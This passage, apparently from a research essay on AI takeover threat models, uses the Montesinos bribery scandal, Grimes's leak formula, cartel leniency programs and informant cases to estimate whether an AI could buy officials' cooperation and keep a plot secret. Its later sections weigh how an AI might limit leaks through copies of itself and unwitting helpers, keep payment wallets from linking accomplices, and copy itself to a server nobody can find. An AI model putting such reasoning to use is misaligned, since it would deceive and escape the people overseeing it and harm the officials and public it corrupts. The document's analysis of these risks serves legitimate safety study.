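This got Montesinos the channel, but it led to noisy protests in Lima and a resolution in the US House of Representatives. When the Inter-American Court of Human Rights took up the case, Fujimori withdrew Peru from the court's jurisdiction. Montesinos took over only one channel this way, and McMillan and Zoido think the trouble it caused gave the other owners more bargaining power.

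Montesinos never bought Channel N, a small cable channel with tens of thousands of subscribers. It belonged to *El Comercio*, which was in good financial health and had been under one family's control since 1898. The family may have valued its reputation too much to sell, or Montesinos may have thought the channel was too small to matter.

Montesinos had a tape in his office that showed him paying an opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. In 2000 his bookkeeper took it, and it reached Fernando Olivera, an opposition politician, who played it at a press conference on September 14. Montesinos had paid two members of Olivera's party to be informants, but they didn't stop Olivera from playing the tape.

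Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people who didn't subscribe. Montesinos warned the other owners that if he fell, they would fall with him. They broadcast the tape anyway, perhaps because so many people had already seen it or heard about it. His payments to these owners had worked while they thought he would stay in power. Once they doubted that, they had less to gain from future payments and more to lose by protecting him.

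Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. Police arrested Montesinos in Venezuela, which returned him to Peru. About 1,600 people who had dealt with him faced criminal charges. He is still in prison, and in November 2026 a court ruled that he must stay there until September 2037 because his sentences for two sets of killings have to be added together (Romero Calle, 2026, *Ex asesor presidencial Vladimiro Montesinos permanecerá en prisión hasta septiembre de 2037*).

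Exposure doesn't always bring down a government. Also in 2000, a Ukrainian opposition politician released secret recordings from President Leonid Kuchma's office, in which Kuchma orders officials to harass opponents and manipulate voting. Thousands of people protested, but Kuchma stayed in power.

McMillan and Zoido point out that Fujimori was already weak when the tape appeared, because the economy was growing slowly and many Peruvians thought he had rigged his reelection that spring. They also think a video of someone taking cash was much harder to deny than a newspaper report. A video is probably easier to deny now, because a politician can say that AI made it.

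### What the prices measure

McMillan and Zoido conclude from the size of the bribes that television was the strongest check on the government. They also raise the simplest objection, that television owners were richer than judges. An extra $10,000 a month could triple a judge's income but would have meant little to the owner of a channel.

They reply that wealth can't be the full explanation because the channels were deep in debt, which is reportedly why the owners were willing to sell. But the debts could also help explain the high prices. Channels 2 and 4 together owed one bank about $13 million. An owner with debts that large might badly need money but find $15,000 a month too little to help. Channels that broadcast propaganda may also lose viewers and advertisers, so part of the bribe may have made up for lost business.

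Hold-up power also weakens the conclusion. If politicians were cheap because Montesinos had 69 to choose from, their price reflects how easily he could replace any one of them, not how much he needed a majority. He spent $300,000 a month on Congress, so a majority was worth at least that much to him, but it may have been worth more.

The government's power over judges probably also lowered the price of bribing them. By 1997, 73% of judges held provisional posts, from which the government could dismiss them, so a judge who refused a bribe might lose their salary as well as the bribe.

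McMillan and Zoido also argue that controlling the judges would have been worthless without controlling the media. They write V(M, J) for the value of control to Montesinos, where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he doesn't, and J is the same for the judges. Their claim is that

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, but V(0, 1) = 0

The last part seems too strong, since a judge helped him take Channel 2 from Ivcher. Controlling the courts was one of the ways he got control of the media.

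The prices also depend on what Montesinos believed, and he may have misjudged Channel N, so they are weak evidence about which institution matters most in a democracy. They better support the idea that an official is cheap to bribe when the briber can easily turn to another, and that people are expensive to bribe when each of them could expose the secret alone.

### What money could replace

The three monthly totals add up to about $3.5 million, or roughly $43 million a year, which would be nearly twice as much in today's money. The AI-run shops have earned far less, but the chatbot Truth Terminal ended up with cryptocurrency worth more than $43 million. An AI that was good at making money might be able to afford bribes on this scale.

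An AI probably wouldn't get those prices, because Montesinos had advantages besides money. He influenced the courts, so the people he bribed had less reason to fear punishment. He also ran the intelligence service and had paid many others, so they could be fairly sure of getting their money. Under the earlier formula, both advantages lower the smallest bribe a person will take.

Suppose a judge has a moral cost of $5,000 for a dishonest ruling and would pay $500,000 to avoid prison. The ruling takes no extra effort. If the judge is sure of the money and sees a 1% chance of prison, the smallest acceptable bribe is $5,000 plus 1% of $500,000, or $10,000. If the offer comes from an unknown account, the judge might see a 10% chance of prison, which raises the cost to $55,000. If the judge also sees only a 50% chance of getting paid, the bribe has to double to $110,000. These numbers are invented,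 but they show how a stranger could have to offer the same judge 11 times as much.

Montesinos's office also let him offer things that only a government can give, such as court rulings, settlements of tax problems and military promotions. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 top military posts, and 13 of those appointees had been his classmates at the military academy. An AI could offer cash instead of a job or school fees, but it couldn't grant military promotions.

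An AI could pay someone in office to do these things, but it would then depend on that person, much as Fujimori depended on Montesinos. When Fujimori threatened to dismiss him in September 2000, Montesinos replied that he could "set the prairie on fire".

Money is a poor substitute for the power to punish. An AI could pay people more to stay loyal, but if someone refused every offer, as Ivcher did, it couldn't take away his citizenship. Montesinos also ran death squads. Although he said that killing prominent people would be clumsy, people who dealt with him had reason to fear him.

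Mutual exposure would also work less well for an AI. The people Montesinos bribed knew his name and could send him to prison, so they could expect him to keep their secret. A judge who took money from an anonymous account could not threaten the payer in the same way. The payer could use the record of the bribe to demand more favors, and a judge who expected this would refuse or ask for much more money. An AI could reduce this risk to the judge by revealing who it was, but the judge could then report it.

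Personal contact might be easier to imitate. Montesinos met people in his office, haggled with them and told them they were all friends. Current AI models can hold conversations like these. McMillan and Zoido doubt how much his talk of friendship meant to people who knew how ruthless he was. But an AI would lack the long history he shared with his former classmates.

An AI could easily do the monitoring that Montesinos needed a staff to do, but it would still need a way to make an owner regret breaking a deal.

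Advertising might be the easiest of Montesinos's methods to copy, because much of it could be legal. The Peruvian state became the country's biggest advertiser, and its advertising spending rose by 52% between 1997 and 1999. Montesinos also asked companies he had deals with to advertise in outlets that supported Fujimori. An AI running a large company could buy a lot of advertising without bribing anyone, and media owners might then hesitate to criticize it. A channel that depended on many advertisers would have less reason to hold back.

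In 2021 Montesinos apparently tried to bribe officials again, this time without his former office, budget or power to punish. Fujimori's daughter Keiko had narrowly lost a presidential election and was challenging the result. WOLA's *Former Peru dictator's spymaster reappears in alleged plot to swing recount* (2021) describes 17 phone calls he made from a naval prison to Pedro Rejas, a retired officer. In one, he seems to suggest paying three of the four members of the electoral tribunal through a middleman.

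The reported price was $1 million each. Receipts from members of the elections board in 2000 were for $10,000 or $15,000. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because the earlier payments were probably monthly, while the later ones would have bought a single decision about who became president. Three of the four members were needed, so each would also have been much better able to hold out for more money than a member of Congress was in 2000.

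Rejas had recorded the calls and made them public. Olivera, who had shown the Kouri tape 21 years earlier, presented the recordings, according to *Peru*, a report by the state news agency Andina. The calls don't show whether any judge would have accepted a bribe. Montesinos could no longer stop the man he was relying on from exposing him.

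## How secrecy fails as more people are involved

Montesinos lost power because his bookkeeper took one tape. Anyone who knows about a plot could expose it, on purpose or by accident. This is a problem for an AI that pays for help, because it makes up for unreliable workers by hiring more of them, and each additional worker might reveal the plot.

### A formula for leaks

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) proposes a formula for how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes, a physicist, wanted to test claims such as that NASA faked the moon landings. He assumed that a single leak from an insider exposes a plot and left out the chance that an outsider discovers it.

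Let p be the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a year, N the number of people who know it and t the number of years. The chance of exposure is then

1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people stay silent for a year, so 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one of them talks. Grimes treats that chance as a steady yearly rate of leaks. The exponential gives the chance that no leak has happened after t years.

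Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. The first was PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) program for collecting internet users' data, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which health officials withheld syphilis treatment from Black men. The third was the FBI laboratory's use of unreliable forensic tests. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

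| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Lowest value of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest of the three estimates to avoid overstating the risk of a leak. Even so, a secret shared by 411,000 people, NASA's peak workforce in 1965, would have a 95% chance of coming out in under four years.

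Smaller groups are much less likely to be exposed. With the same p, 1,000 people have only a 4% chance of exposure over ten years. Grimes writes that a plot must involve fewer than 1,000 people to last more than ten years, but his limit is based on accepting only a 5% risk, and his table gives a maximum of 1,257 people at that risk. It would take about 17,600 people for the chance of exposure within ten years to reach 50%.

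If p were 1%, 100 people would have a 47% chance of exposure in a single year. In an earlier example with an invented 2% chance per accomplice, recruiting more than 50 people did a plot more harm than good. For a plot lasting one year, the FBI estimate would raise that threshold to about 4,000 people and the PRISM estimate to about 245,000. These results depend heavily on p, which nobody has measured well.

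### Problems with the numbers

Three days after Grimes's paper appeared, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out an error in how he treated groups that shrink as members die. His graph for 5,000 aging plotters showed the chance of exposure rising to 38% after 29 years and then falling, which is impossible because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this by adding up the risk over time. His results for groups of constant size stayed the same.

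Another commenter in the same discussion objected that three cases can't establish a general value of p when one is more than 50 times the others. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. This is a fair defense of his conclusion about the moon landings, but it doesn't help estimate how likely a real accomplice is to talk.

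The formula also limits the chance of exposure in the first year to 63%, however many people know, because the yearly rate of leaks can't rise above one. But if 1,000 people each had a 1% chance of talking in a year, the chance that all stayed silent for that year would be about 1 in 23,000. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t), avoids this limit. It gives the same 4% for Grimes's 1,000 people, but 63% instead of 47% for the 100 people with a p of 1%.

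Because of the ceiling, the answer depends on the unit of time. The 2016 paper estimates that a secret shared by 714,000 drug company employees would take about 3.2 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses weeks instead of years, and in that version the same secret would take only about 56 weeks. The ceiling makes large plots seem less likely to be exposed than they should, so correcting it would strengthen Grimes's case against them.

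The number of people is a bigger problem. For PRISM, Grimes counted the NSA's whole staff, although he thought far fewer people knew about the program. If only 300 knew, p would be about 100 times higher. His low figure would therefore be badly misleading for a small group in which everyone knows the plan. It implies that 100 accomplices could keep a crime secret for about 1,700 years before the chance of exposure reached 50%.

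### Plots that succeed before anyone finds out

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, collects philosophers' objections to Grimes and adds several of his own. David Coady, one of those philosophers, objects that a plot may succeed before it is exposed. An AI might need secrecy only until it had a particular machine or had copied itself somewhere safe. With 100 accomplices and a p of 1%, the simpler formula gives a 63% chance of exposure within a year but only 8% within a month.

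Coady also points out that nobody can list the plots that stayed secret. An estimate based only on exposed plots may therefore overstate how likely people are to talk. Grimes accepts this possibility but thinks his other assumptions more than offset it by favoring the plotters.

Grimes counted 25 years for the Tuskegee study, starting in 1947, when he considered that it had become unethical because penicillin could cure syphilis. Hagen argues that the study lasted 40 years. Officials had been deceiving the men since 1932, and counting from then would lower the Tuskegee estimate to about 2.6 in a million. The study is also an odd example of a secret, since the researchers published their results in medical journals.

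A leak also may not expose anything. Hagen gives the example of Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, who said in 2006 that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Little changed. Snowden had documents to prove what he said. Some of Hagen's other examples are weaker, such as supposed confessions to a part in President Kennedy's murder, which people may have ignored for good reason. Similarly, if someone tells the police that an anonymous account paid them to photograph a warehouse, that won't expose an AI unless somebody investigates.

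Economists who study cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high, have the same problem with missing cases. Harrington and Chang (2009) write in *Birth and Death of Cartels* that "we observe only the population of discovered cartels." They partly get around this by working out how the lifetimes of discovered cartels should change when a new policy makes detection more likely.

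### A race to confess

Like paid accomplices, cartel members can't enforce their agreement in court, and each earns money by staying silent. *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels* (Zhou, 2011) reports that cartels the European Commission discovered between 1985 and 2011 had lasted more than eight years on average.

Governments try to break up cartels with leniency programs. In the European Union, the first member to report a cartel pays no fine if the Commission isn't already investigating, and members who confess later may get a reduced fine.

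Suppose a firm makes $1 million a year from a cartel and would have to pay a $10 million fine if somebody else exposed it. If the firm looks only one year ahead, staying silent is worthwhile as long as the chance of being exposed is below 10%. With one partner, the firm can accept up to a 10% chance that the partner confesses, but with ten partners, it can accept only about a 1% chance for each.

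Grimes's model assumes that each person's chance of exposing the secret, p, stays the same however many people know. Under a leniency program, though, a larger group gives each member more reason to confess before the others do. A laboratory experiment by Le Coq, Spagnolo and colleagues supports the idea. When the first person to report got immunity, high fines strongly deterred cartels even if there was no chance of outside detection. Distrust among members seemed to be the main reason.

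The best evidence from real cartels comes from Borrell, García and colleagues (2024), in *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability*. They compared cartels that had access to a leniency program with cartels that did not, which was possible because the EU introduced leniency in 1996 and Spain did so for its national cases in 2008. They found that the average lifetime of discovered cartels roughly doubled at first and later fell by about 57%.

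Harrington and Chang's theory predicts the early rise. The least stable cartels break up as soon as the program starts, so investigators mostly find the more stable ones, which have already lasted for years. Later, cartels that form under the program collapse sooner. Part of the later fall may be due to the limited period the data cover, since a cartel that began after 1996 and appears in data ending in 2018 can't have lasted more than 22 years.

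Zhou found the same pattern, but only five of the European cartels in that study formed after the EU revised its program in 2002, so the long-run result relies on American cases. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) examined 20 years of US cases and also concluded that leniency probably improved both detection and deterrence.

Leniency had an even clearer effect on how cases began. In Borrell and colleagues' data, the Commission started 72% of cases on its own initiative before the EU program, while under the program 72% began with a cartel member's application for leniency. Some of those cartels might have been discovered anyway. Firms seem most willing to confess when they already fear an investigation, and many American applicants come forward only after one has started.

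The effect can also weaken. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that leniency applications in OECD member countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. One possible reason is that a firm that escapes a fine by confessing may still face lawsuits from its customers. Another is that authorities relied so heavily on confessions that they looked for fewer cartels themselves, which made silence safer. Across a wider group of countries, applications recovered to 383 in 2023, the most since 2016 (OECD, 2025), but fell by 20% the next year, according to later OECD figures.

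An accomplice to arson has less to gain from such a program than a firm does, unless prosecutors are willing to forgive the arson. An accomplice who knows only the name of an online account also has little to offer prosecutors.

### Rewards, informants and undercover police

Governments can also pay people to talk. In January 2026 the US Justice Department announced the first reward under its new program for people who report antitrust crimes, such as price-fixing. It paid $1 million to a person who had reported bid-rigging at EBLOCK, an online marketplace for used cars. Foley's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Antitrust Whistleblower Award* (2026) notes that the company had agreed to a criminal fine of $3.28 million, so the reward was about 30% of the fine. According to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), an official described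 a "frenzy" of new reports in the program's first eight months.

Nobody yet knows how many of those reports will lead to convictions. The *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) attributes only 3% of antitrust actions in 2025 to whistleblowers, compared with 11% to leniency applicants, 25% to the authorities' own initiative and 32% to complaints. The source of the other 29% was unknown. These figures also include cases in which a single company abused its market power, so there was no partner who could confess.

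Someone who helps an AI for money may betray it for more money, and the AI is at a disadvantage if it has to outbid a government. Suppose it has 20 accomplices and the government offers $100,000 to the first one who reports the plot. The government pays only once, but the AI has to make silence worth $100,000 to each of the 20, because any of them could claim the reward. On the same assumptions as for the front person holding $100,000, that takes about $1,000 a month per person, or $20,000 in total. The accomplices may also trust the government's promise of money more than the AI's.

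This favors the government only if an informant can avoid prison. A person who expects a nine-year sentence won't confess to arson for $100,000. The reward works best on people who haven't done anything illegal, including those who have just refused the AI's offer, like many of the informants in the Australian murder plots.

Police can also join a plot themselves, as they did in about half of the Australian plots that failed. An AI that hires strangers online is especially vulnerable to this. If one in 200 people who accept its suspicious jobs is an undercover officer, hiring 100 people gives a 39% chance of hiring at least one officer. The true share could be much higher, because officers would look for such jobs and could use AI to run many false worker accounts. An officer who is hired can also keep working to learn who else is involved before exposing the plot.

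One informant can sometimes expose thousands of people. Until 2021 the FBI secretly ran Anom, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals. An informant who had been developing the phones offered them to the FBI in the hope of a lighter sentence, and received about $180,000 in fees and expenses. Police collected about 27 million messages from more than 12,000 phones and arrested over 800 people.

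### Control against security

The criminals who used Anom needed phones because they had people to manage. Shapiro, in *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013), argues that every covert group faces a version of this problem. Its leaders can't do everything themselves, and the people they rely on may waste money or attack the wrong targets. To prevent this, the leaders need reports, accounts and regular messages, all of which a government can obtain.

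In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, emailed members in Yemen to complain about their expenses, asking why they had bought a new fax machine for $470 and what had happened to the two old ones. An American journalist later found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul. Like any employer, al-Zawahiri had a principal-agent problem, and his attempt to solve it left a record.

A group can give up some control to stay safe, but its members then make more mistakes. According to Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015), Shapiro finds this reassuring because secrecy normally keeps such groups from working well. He calls the September 11 attacks "the exception that proves the rule". Al-Qaeda prepared them partly in Afghanistan, where it was safe enough to organize openly, and it has not been that safe since.

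An AI would face the same choice with hired people. In the earlier example, a stranger doing a $25 task had to expect a check on 40% of jobs, so 100 jobs would need 40 checks. If each check leaves a photograph or message with a 0.5% chance of reaching investigators, the chance that at least one reaches them is about 18%. A regular worker with future jobs to lose would need only ten checks, which lowers the chance to about 5%. But a worker who has done all 100 jobs knows far more than a stranger who has done one.

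Payments create records even if the AI checks nothing. In Europe, a single wallet linked three saboteurs. A separate wallet for each person would be safer, but the AI would have to fund every wallet without linking them. Workers paid from a new account each time also have less reason to expect the next payment.

An AI could read a million reports from its workers, but this ability is less useful for hidden work than for open work because each report would still exist on somebody's phone.

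### Helpers with little to reveal

Only people who know about the deception count toward Grimes's N. This is the main reason a large project can stay secret, as the Manhattan Project mostly did. An AI could keep N low by relying on copies of itself and unwitting helpers.

Unwitting helpers can still reveal what they saw, such as an address. Suppose five people know the plan and 200 help without knowing it, and each of the 200 is 1% as likely to give it away as each of the five. Together, the 200 add as much risk as two more people who know the plan. If the AI needed 2,000 unwitting helpers, they would add as much risk as 20 more people who know it.

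People outside the plot can also discover it. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith's observation that the people who exposed Grimes's three scandals worked for the same institutions as the conspirators and discovered what they were doing. For an AI, such a person might be an engineer at the company that developed it or a clerk at a bank. These people could notice something strange even if the AI kept its helpers ignorant.

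### An employer that can't go to prison

Prison deters a human ringleader, and the prospect of a shorter sentence can get one to inform on others. Neither works in the same way on an AI. It can't trade its helpers' names for leniency, which might reassure them. But a human boss can refuse to answer questions, while police who seize an AI's server may be able to read everything it has recorded, including whom it paid.

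What an AI stands to lose from exposure is its ability to keep operating. Suppose each of its plots has a 10% chance of success. If nobody can stop it after a failure, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, and it could go on trying. If each failure carries a 50% chance that people shut it down or cut off its money for good, its chance of ever succeeding is only

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.18

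If an AI runs on its developer's computers, the developer can read its logs, change how it behaves and stop every copy. If a copy were running on a server that nobody could find, police could arrest its helpers and freeze an account without reaching the AI itself. It might lose its money and contacts each time, but it could start again under another name.

Exposure is therefore more dangerous to an AI that people already control, unless it expects them to replace it soon anyway.
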